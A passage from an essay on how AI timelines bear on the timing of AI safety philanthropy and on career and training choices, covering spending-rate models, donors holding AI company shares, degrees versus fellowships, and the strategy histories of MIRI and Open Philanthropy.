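Here *r* is the return on investments, *d* is the donor's discount rate, and *γ* measures how steeply the benefits of extra spending diminish. For a donor who cares equally about all future years, *d* can be the yearly chance that AI makes her money useless. If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, *γ* is 1 and the share equals *d*, whatever her investments earn. She should then spend about 6% of her fund a year if the chance is 6%, and 15% if it is 15%. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, *γ* is 0.5, and with a 7% return the shares become 5% and 23%.

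### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They modeled most of these factors together to work out how fast funders as a group should spend their capital to give humanity the best chance of building safe AI.

The funder in the model buys safety research and influence over AI development. Both build up over time, so research paid for in one year can still help ten years later. The model accounts for AI timelines, the growth of capital, how quickly returns diminish, and how much competition there is to influence developers. Cook and Corlouer also allow for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives, when the funder learns the arrival date and so spends nearly everything she has left. This makes saving more attractive, because she is less likely to have unspent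 money when AGI arrives.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was then spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5–15% better than spending only the interest.

In all the results of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely year for AGI. This doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the model, as one reader who noticed the pattern wondered. In a forecast skewed toward later years, most of the probability falls after the most likely year, and a fund that is still growing can do more in those years. But a funder who follows such a schedule has to accept that AI could easily arrive while she still has most of her money.

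*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about timelines. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, learned that they were short and changed her spending to match would do 40% better, while one who made the opposite correction would do 20% better. A funder who raises her probability of early AI arrival from 40% to 50% would gain far less.

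The recommended percentages are now mostly out of date, since the forecasts behind them are four years old and AI companies have since made many potential donors rich. Another model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, has donors choose a spending rate once a decade, which is too coarse for anyone who expects AI within five years. But it usefully drops the assumption that money becomes worthless after AGI.

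### Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Many of the largest potential donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, so they will tend to be richest if AI comes soon, which would also leave them the least time to spend the money. Forethought notes that on longer timelines, today's leading companies are more likely to lose their value in an AI winter or fall behind new rivals.

Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of such shares. If AI arrives in 2029, they will be worth $10 billion, but safety organizations will be able to use only $2 billion well in time. If AI arrives in 2040, a crash will have cut their value to $500 million. If she sells half now and gives away the proceeds, she will still have $5 billion in the early case, more than the organizations can use. In the late case she will have $250 million less, but will have funded $500 million of work many years earlier. Selling half works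 out well on these invented numbers, but it would work out much worse if the field could use all $10 billion in 2029.

Anthropic's rise in value shows how much a donor can gain by holding on to shares. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the pledges at $112 billion, about three times the earlier estimate.

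Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If AI matches top experts before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, an employee who starts giving that spring will have at most about nine months before it does.

### What the large funders have done

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has sped up its spending on technical AI safety. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and it has said that it spent too slowly in 2024. Transformer reports that the organization also published an appeal for more funders in October 2025, admitting that it held a large share of AI safety philanthropy and asking others to correct its blind spots.

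The new AI fortunes are far larger, but their owners have made few commitments about when to spend them. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, and the founders haven't settled the timing or the recipients. They can fulfill the pledges by moving shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that may hold money for years before passing it to a charity. The founders can give away almost all their shares and still jointly hold a majority of the votes, so they don't need to delay giving to keep control of the company.

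Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the fund is a company Anthropic owns, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year as a nonprofit foundation would. Trammell's model suggests this exemption can be valuable, because when impatient donors control most of the money for a cause, a small patient donor would give up nearly her whole budget to avoid a minimum payout. But the exemption would also let the fund hold its money until after AI had transformed the world.

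The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. Much of this new wealth may go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of what its fund might address, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, and the company's president expects more support for disease research.

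### Whether the field can use tens of billions

A commenter on *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems* guessed that the AI safety field spends $500 million or more a year. Some people in the field think it could use many times that. In a 2025 talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of the nonprofit funding platform Manifund pointed out that the world spends 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe, and that nonprofits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change.

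The comparison with climate change shows how much a mature field can spend, but not how quickly a young field can reach that level. Forethought doubts that donors could find useful ways to spend tens of billions if AI came soon, because there would be little time to start projects or train researchers. This is partly why MacAskill and Taylor think funders have more leverage if AI arrives closer to 2035.

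Part of the shortage is a lack of people who can evaluate grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving noted that when its technical safety team tripled in size, its grants grew by almost as much and the good done per dollar stayed about the same. In late 2025 three investigators handled the whole $140 million. At that rate, giving away $10 billion a year would take more than 200 investigators, but Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. His experience suggests that Coefficient Giving was missing good projects when it gave only $40 million a year, but it is weak evidence about whether $10 billion worth of good projects exist.

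Politics can absorb money much faster. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) points to the $20 billion that will go into the 2026 American elections. But Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Some safety organizations also can't take the new money. METR, for example, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives because it has to judge those companies' models impartially.

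Rapid growth has also gone badly before. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how effective altruists had only begun to reckon with the effects of sudden wealth on their community when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and a major source of the money, collapsed in 2022.

Donors who can give freely today have an advantage over those who must wait. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges individuals and small funders to give before it arrives, especially to neglected projects that the biggest funders won't support. A $100,000 grant that lets two people start an organization in 2026 could give a large donor something worth funding in 2028.

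### Saving money to buy AI labor

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion. They argue that donors don't have to spend it before AGI arrives. Once AI can fully replace human workers, a donor could use as many AIs as researchers as she could afford, without having to recruit and train people. They could work on pandemic defenses, interpretability, or neglected theoretical questions. MacAskill and Davidson also think her investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, because financial markets don't seem to have priced in transformative AI.

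At the low end of that range, the donor's savings grow tenfold. If there is a 50% chance that she can still use the money well during the intelligence explosion, each dollar she saves gives her five usable dollars in expectation. Saving is then better if each of those dollars does more than a fifth as much good as a dollar given today.

Carol N thinks it will do far less than that, because other donors already own AI shares and will get richer too. She imagines a donor who could give $1 billion now, which would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for her money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Carol N expects from other AI fortunes will also have grown tenfold, so her gift will be only about 1% of the total. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the funding, she should give now.

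The result depends heavily on how much of the other money goes to the same cause. If only 2% did, the donor would still supply about a third of the funding after waiting. That is less than half, but it could be worth more during the intelligence explosion if those months matter much more than the present. Cheap AI labor doesn't increase her share, since other donors can buy it at the same price. It helps mainly by giving a large fund something to buy when there aren't enough people to hire.

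Donors can't count on the tenfold return either. A reader of the essay on Manifund's site objected that if such profits were easy to foresee, many more people would already be buying the shares. A donor also needs AI systems that can choose what to study, which today's systems do poorly, and companies willing to sell her access to them.

Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He expects that by the time the donor spends her savings, humanity will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of money available, and that investing in AI will, if anything, have sped up the danger. Carol N replied that the two men disagree partly about how much is at stake if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks some futures in which it survives are vastly better than others, so he has more reason to save money to influence which one happens. A donor whose main concern is preventing AI takeover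 has less reason to wait, because much of the work must happen before AI is powerful enough to attempt one.

The two sides disagree most about the next three years. According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N recommends 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, those amounts are about 1.5% and 9–15% a year. Carol N's figures are close to the simple formula's result with logarithmic returns for a donor with timelines like Greenblatt's. MacAskill's figure would be too low even for a donor with Ord's timelines, unless money will be much more useful during the intelligence explosion than it is now.

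They agree more about what to fund first. MacAskill thinks the best gifts today are often those that let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He worries that his whole argument could fail if learning to give well on a large scale takes years of practice that AI labor can't shorten. Carol N thinks ordinary grants already provide that practice, since organizations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need to see the results. A large donor saving most of her money for AI labor should therefore still spend enough now to build a team of grantmakers and test a range of organizations. MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. A donor with $50,000 doesn't need AI labor to absorb her money, because a single young organization could use it this year.

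## Career and training choices

Someone starting a career can spend a few years training so that her later work does more good, but AI may arrive before she does that work. A donor who invests money to give later takes a similar risk.

### A two-year master's degree

Levin's essay for Multiplier considers a policy worker who would study for a degree from January 2027 to December 2028. Levin assumes that the degree's 40% boost would last until the end of 2036, when the rest of her résumé would matter more. Studying and working came out equal if AI was certain to arrive at the end of 2033.

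The table uses the two sets of weights from earlier, Greenblatt's decision importance and Levin's version adjusted for leverage, instead of that single date. If she takes the degree, she loses all the weight on the period when she is studying and gains 40% of the weight on each later period up to 2036.

| Period | Decision importance | Effect of the degree | Adjusted for leverage | Effect of the degree |
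|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | −15 | 44% | −44 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | +10 | 24% | +10 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | +8 | 19% | +8 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 0 | 13% | 0 |
| Total | | +3 | | −26 |

Levin's leverage weights reverse the result because they make work before 2029 three times as valuable as work in 2029–2036. The degree is no longer worth taking once that ratio exceeds 1.2. At a ratio of three, it would have to double her impact to be worthwhile, and at 1.5 it would have to increase her impact by 50%. Leverage after 2036 doesn't affect the result, because the benefit of the degree has ended by then.

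Levin also assumes that her impact stays the same if she works instead. If two years in the job made her just 10% more effective, the degree would be the worse choice even without the leverage weights, because she would gain 13.5 points and lose 15. She would probably improve that much. When John Teichman of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, he heard that people learn how government works mainly through direct experience. But some government jobs require a policy or law degree, and someone who wants one of those jobs might gain far more than 40% from the degree.

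Shorter or part-time training is easier to justify. Under Levin's leverage weights, the degree would make up for the impact she lost if she could keep up 60% of her normal impact while studying. A three-month fellowship at the start of 2027 would make up for the lost time if it made her about 7% more effective through 2036. Levin himself is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and says he probably won't go back.

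### Why a graduate and an official should choose differently

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. AI companies might automate AI research within a couple of years, or in the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. He thinks younger people should generally prepare for automation in the early 2030s, while established people, who have less room to become more influential, can focus on the scenario where it happens within a couple of years.

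He reasons that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26% a year. If the AI safety field grows at 25% a year, the top of MacAskill and Taylor's range for effective altruism, and each person's work becomes proportionally less valuable, the two effects almost cancel out. The chance that AI arrives first then favours working sooner. With hundredfold growth, or about 58% a year, the graduate should plan to contribute later, even if AI has a 15% chance of arriving each year.

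Todd's multiples are rough guesses about people who succeed. Most graduates who enter government never become senior officials, so the average graduate should expect slower growth than either figure implies. Todd thinks most people should feel more urgency than they did ten years ago, but he doesn't want them to treat the choice as "three years or nothing".

Delaney and Ord advise people to consider their position, as well as their beliefs about timelines, when choosing what to specialize in. Delaney thinks work on an AI company's internal policies can matter on very short timelines and US government work can matter on almost any timeline, while work on Chinese domestic policy or in middle powers suits longer timelines. A student in Beijing and a safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore sensibly make different career choices even if they share a forecast.

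### Whether to do a doctorate

NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, reports in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* that people who earned doctorates in computer and information sciences from US universities in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years from starting the doctoral program. A student who starts in September 2027 and takes that long will finish in spring 2033. Under Ord's forecast, she has about a 70% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Extending the forecast Greenblatt gave before METR's November report at the same yearly rate gives her only about a one-in-three chance of finishing before AI research is fully automated.

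However, doctoral students can do useful research before they graduate. Suppose a student would do half as much good each year during the doctorate as she would in a safety job. To be worth it, the doctorate would have to make her about 29% more effective afterwards with the decision-importance weights, or about 82% with Levin's leverage weights. If her doctoral research would be as good as her work in the job, she loses nothing by studying.

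*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, argues that most academic papers on AI safety have no effect on the world. Academics can't see which problems companies urgently need to solve, usually have too little computing power to study the largest models, and may wait months to find out whether a project worked. AI employers also care more about good work than degrees, and the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

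The same essay gives several reasons to do a doctorate anyway. Students can try their own ideas, watch them fail and gradually learn which ones are promising. A doctoral place can be easier to get than a safety job, and someone who uses it for safety research may be replacing a student with other interests. Someone who can't get a safety job also gives up much less by studying than the student in the calculation does. One reader recommended a doctorate to anyone who wants to do research, saying that it is the easiest source of funding and that students can do fellowships along the way.

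80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, first published in 2023, advises strong software engineers to apply immediately for jobs contributing to experiments, even if they have no background in machine learning. It says that someone who could get into a top-ten doctoral program in machine learning would be on track to lead research. The advice to engineers may be more outdated, because AI can now do much of the engineering.

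### How quickly fellowships produce researchers

Fellowships are much faster. The main MATS program lasts 12 weeks and pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher. In a follow-up about five months after the program, MATS found that 61% of the 36 people in its 2024 extension phase were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were doing independent research, so full-time work didn't always mean a job with an employer.

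MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and found that 12 of 33 respondents from its two newest cohorts had published something since the program, compared with 22 of 30 from the two cohorts before. This suggests that many fellows need several more months to publish. But the survey was voluntary, so successful alumni may have been more likely to answer, and the older cohorts may have been stronger.

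For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 profiles of current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He judged many cases by eye and could include only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. He also found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so three months may not be enough for everyone. About 30 people had taken jobs at leading AI companies but weren't explicitly on safety teams.

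None of these figures shows how many people entered the field because of the fellowships. If 80% of a program's fellows work in AI safety but 60% would have done so anyway, the program raised that share by only 20 percentage points. Fellows also have strong skills before they start, so comparing a 12-week fellowship with a 5.6-year doctorate is misleading.

When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let alumni do more good in any job, but a stronger résumé may only help them get jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have taken, unless it helps employers recognize talent they would have missed.

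Applicants also can't count on getting a fellowship. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the MATS program for summer 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence up to April 2026, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It also suggests that rushed selection may turn away many promising people. Someone who wants a fellowship should apply to several and have another plan.

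### Fewer junior jobs

The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but employers say they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. Teichman's interviewees told MATS that each senior person can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organizations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Some interviewees said a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether a fellow could work independently.

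AI is making this harder for juniors. The interviewees said experienced engineers use AI agents more effectively because they notice and correct badly designed code that junior engineers often accept. Within two to five years, the interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose research directions and manage AI systems. Chen and colleagues' AI systems that do research had already beaten people at one technical task, finding methods that raise a fixed score.

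Job advertisements fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight safety organizations on June 17. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Data from a single day can't show whether AI caused this or whether junior jobs used to be more common, and organizations fill some jobs without advertising them. One reader of the MATS findings asked how accurate employers' earlier predictions had been and was told that nobody had formally checked.

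If the employers are right, new researchers should practice choosing questions and checking AI-written work as soon as they can, rather than spend years learning only how to run experiments that other people design. This slightly strengthens the case for a doctorate in which students choose their own projects, and weakens it for one in which a supervisor assigns them. Training researchers who are a year or two from being able to supervise others also becomes especially valuable, because each new mentor lets an organization take on several juniors.

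### Changing careers in the middle

Experienced people may not need to retrain for long. Todd of 80,000 Hours has seen people move into AI safety within months. He recommends that they take a short course, choose a type of work that suits them, and ask people at target organizations what would best prepare them for a job in three months. He then suggests applying widely and using any spare time to produce work that shows employers their skills.

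Todd suggests that people who get no job offers spend one or two years in a company, a government or another cause that teaches them a useful skill. They can also help without changing jobs, for example by donating. He admits that many of the jobs are very competitive.

People disagree about how much a newcomer needs to learn. In *AI safety is maturing*, several participants said that for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, while the judgment and outside contacts needed for senior work take years or decades to build. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a harder transition. Its author found moving from organizing effective altruism groups to building the AI safety field "long and bumpy" and needed a six-month fellowship to do it.

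Both views are plausible because the jobs differ. An accountant can often join a large safety organization with little knowledge of AI, but someone who decides which researchers to train needs to know which skills the field will lack next year. The review also says that people can manage researchers without being great researchers, so an experienced manager may be useful sooner by managing than by retraining as a scientist.

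### Students still at school

On Ord's forecast, a 16-year-old who expects to finish university in 2032 has about a three-in-four chance of graduating before transformative AI arrives. Even if she thinks it will probably arrive before then, she can do little about it at 16, so she gives up little by preparing for later dates.

Telling her to hurry could harm her career if AI comes late. Suppose she skips university in 2028 to test AI models. By 2040 she might be 30, without the mathematics she needs for deeper research and with experience mainly in work that AI took over years earlier. Her early work would have to be very valuable to make up for that, and employers already have more junior applicants than they can supervise. She could learn about AI safety and do small projects during the holidays without giving up her education.

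Todd thinks AI strengthens the case for learning a skilled physical trade if someone was already undecided about university. He doesn't think someone who could become a consultant should train as a plumber to escape automation, because pay for office work would have to fall a long way first. He also expects the ability to learn quickly and change direction to become more valuable.

### Choices that can be reversed

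Delaying or interrupting study to work is often easier to reverse than it looks. Someone who takes a policy job in 2027 can usually apply for a master's degree in 2029, and a student who takes a leave of absence may keep her place. But a student who declines an exceptional doctoral offer may never get another, so she should ask to defer it before turning it down.

Levin considers a master's degree a fairly flexible investment, because it is still useful for many kinds of work if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at a particular kind of AI in 2040 is less flexible, since it could be useless if AI turns out differently. General skills such as statistics, management and clear writing are safer choices for people who are very unsure about the date.

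A doctorate is reversible too, though students often find it hard to leave because quitting feels like failure. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* recounts how deciding before starting to reconsider later and be ready to quit made it easier for the writer to leave when the research no longer seemed useful. A student who starts in 2027 could set a review for early 2029 and write down in advance what would make her leave, such as a job offer from a safety team or a supervisor who won't let her choose her own questions.

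## How earlier timeline beliefs shaped the field

People have planned around AI timelines for more than 25 years, long enough to check how some of those plans turned out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) left especially good records of what they expected and why they changed course. However, money, new AI models and politics often changed at the same time as their timelines.

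### From speeding up AI to aligning it

Early writers on the "singularity", the point when machines smarter than people begin to transform the world, expected it within decades. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, a date well within the range of forecasts planners cite today.

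MIRI grew out of this movement. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organization had turned to alignment. A better forecast of when AI would arrive wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because hurrying towards dangerous AI is a bad plan on any timeline.

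From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. It then made agent foundations its main research program. MIRI was still tiny, with a budget that GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put at about $1 million a year.

### MIRI's shorter timelines in 2017

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff said they now thought AGI was more likely to come soon. They pointed to growing investment and to AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without a major conceptual breakthrough. This suggested that other human skills might need fewer breakthroughs than staff had expected. The change was modest, since MIRI still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

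Shorter timelines led MIRI to conclude that few important newcomers would have time to enter the field, so MIRI's relationships with OpenAI, DeepMind and other existing groups mattered more. It also concluded that AGI was more likely to resemble current machine learning, which changed what was worth studying. MIRI said it had already been shifting its priorities in both ways for other reasons, and that shorter timelines made it move faster and more confidently.

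Beliefs about timelines also made MIRI more secretive. In 2018 it stopped disclosing much of its research by default, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It kept its new exploratory research private partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner and partly to spare researchers from weighing the risks of publishing each result.

MIRI grew more because of new funding than because of beliefs about timelines. Cryptocurrency donors gave generously in 2017, and Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years. MIRI (2017) said that major new support meant it could expand its research team quickly. By 2020 it was spending more than $7.4 million a year, over four times its 2016 budget.

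In its new research, MIRI tried to find foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it partly because progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

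### Open Philanthropy's one-in-ten chance

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016 without believing that transformative AI would probably arrive soon. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization, defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He thought expert surveys were too superficial to rely on and put more weight on long conversations with three young AI researchers who were his friends, one of whom was Amodei.

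The 10% estimate clearly affected how Karnofsky prioritized AI. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he said that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been a focus area but a lower priority. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions grow slowly. The possibility of early arrival also weakened his old objection that future AI would be too different for current technical research to help. He had also changed his mind about that research because researchers convinced him that some problems were worth studying whenever AI arrived.

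In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years, eight times what it gave MIRI that October. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Timelines explain only part of this choice. Open Philanthropy also wanted to learn from OpenAI, make safety research more respectable and influence the company's policies. The people involved had close personal ties as well. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant.

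Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would be important, but that doesn't show that its grant made AI safer. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* said Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that any board member's effect is hard to show. Critics feared the grant had sped up AI development. At $10 million a year, it was large compared with OpenAI's 2017 expenses of about $32 million. However, the discussion describes OpenAI's Sam Altman as happy to have Open Philanthropy join but not dependent on it, which suggests that OpenAI would have carried on without the grant.

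### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In 2020 Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explained in 2022 that the forecast seemed important because Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably controlled most of the money in AI safety. Researchers at Epoch AI found her model the most compelling of the detailed ones they reviewed.

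In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The date changed partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, which made the forecast event easier to reach. She also thought developers might be able to train such AI on shorter tasks, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

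The effect of Cotra's 2050 median on grants is hard to isolate because Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority four years before her report, based on a 10% chance that transformative AI would come early. A funder who thought early arrival had a reasonable chance had the same reason to fund the field, even if her median was 2050. A late median might have made slow projects look safer, but the shortage of projects ready for funding, which Karnofsky had described in 2016, had the same effect.

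The report had a clearer effect on debate, because critics could change individual assumptions and see how the forecast changed. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* did this and got earlier dates, and by December 2023 its author's median was 2030 or earlier. Another reader recalled adjusting the inputs and getting about 2030. A funder who trusted the original median was therefore relying heavily on Cotra's inputs, even if the funder thought the model itself was sound.

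Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that most of the assumptions critics had challenged turned out to be right, but that the resulting forecast was about twenty years too late. Since transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, "too late" means later than most current forecasts.

### What changed after ChatGPT

MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities in 2023. It already had short timelines, and the release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 around that time made some of its staff more pessimistic. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away.

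Shorter timelines gave MIRI reason to doubt that technical research would finish in time, but its new hope for politics came from the public response to AI. Yudkowsky's article calling for an international shutdown of AI development was *Time* magazine's most-read page for a week. Hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. When MIRI's chief executive attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking everyone how likely AI was to cause doom.

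Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, thought research was still MIRI's greatest strength over the medium to long term, especially research that could support safety standards. A reader of the strategy update argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence about whether others could solve it.

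The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Toner observed that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant roughly 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years. Now "short" often means less than five years, and many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Erdil's median of 2045 for the automation of remote work counts as long today, but it is about as far away as the window Karnofsky called urgent in 2016. Someone who accepted Karnofsky's reasons for starting work in 2016 can't reasonably treat a 20-year timeline as a reason to do nothing now.

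In January 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum said that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. It recommended sharply discounting plans that needed several years, and argued that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could make preparing for its early arrival a top priority. It also recommended spending less effort on European regulators and on a national version of California's failed AI safety bill, and more on winning over Republicans. The main reason for these changes was Donald Trump's election, which would have required rethinking those plans even if AI were 20 years away.

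The post also advised people to work at leading AI companies, because outsiders might lose access to the best models. One reader replied that openly available models had been catching up, and that safety researchers at the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. The author still expected insiders to matter most around the time AGI arrived, so they disagreed partly about which year to prepare for.

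### What paid off, what didn't and what came late

Open Philanthropy's plan to get more people working on AI safety looks like one of the better early choices. Karnofsky chose it partly because it could help in many scenarios, including ones where the specific research he funded proved useless. The field is now much larger, and anyone who expects AI to arrive soon benefits from people who trained when it seemed further away.

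Ord's long projects also had time to make a difference, though he hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. Around 2016 Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to start, and Ord had no idea what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field. Giving What We Can is weaker evidence about timelines, because Ord started it to help people in poor countries.

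MIRI's record is mixed. One employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is an insider's judgment, and ideas can be influential without making AI safer. The research MIRI began in 2017 was much less successful, and because MIRI kept a lot of it private, other researchers had less chance to learn from the failure. If the work contained little that could have helped anyone build AGI, the secrecy probably did more harm than good.

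Efforts to persuade the public may have started too late. In MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky warned that people wouldn't know how far away AGI was until very near the end, so they would have to act without knowing. Yet MIRI made the public and policymakers its main audience only after ChatGPT was released. In 2016, Karnofsky thought regulation would probably be unhelpful at that stage and worried that publicity could bring it on too early, but he wanted to fund experts who could work out when it would make sense. More of that work by 2020 might have given politicians better proposals in 2023, though they might well have ignored a public campaign before they had seen ChatGPT.

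A mistaken date can't fully explain why Coefficient Giving spent too slowly in 2024, because forecasts had already moved much earlier by then.

### Why results are a poor test

A good decision can turn out badly, as with the book Ord imagined finishing too late. The MIRI employee defended another ambitious research push, in 2020 and 2021, in the same way, calling it "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. But we would expect both a reasonable long shot and a hopeless project to fail, so we can't tell from the outcome which one this was.

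Forecasts are also hard to judge from one outcome. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that won't refute Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10%. If transformative AI arrives by then, the outcome will favor Cotra's 35% over a forecast of exactly 10% by a factor of 3.5, but it won't show that 35% was right. Some judgments of past decisions could still change too. People may wish Open Philanthropy had spent faster if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and MIRI may seem to have given up on its research too early if it arrives in 2045.

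Decisions are best judged using predictions that people wrote down before they knew the result. Soares scored MIRI's yearly research progress from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with his predictions. For 2016, he had predicted a 1 for research on how an AI can trust a smarter successor and later scored it a 4, while research on making AI tolerate its designers' errors got a 1 after he had predicted a 3. Even people doing the research could badly misjudge its progress a year ahead, so one failed program is weak evidence that its leaders chose poorly. Outsiders could better judge MIRI's decision to pursue its 2017 research if MIRI had also published how likely it thought that research was to succeed by 2020.

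## Urgency, burnout and judgement

Critics say that the urgency of short AI timelines exhausts people, narrows their thinking, and leads whole groups to expect AI earlier than the evidence justifies. Each claim needs its own evidence, because showing that a belief exhausts people does not show that it is false.

### How common burnout is

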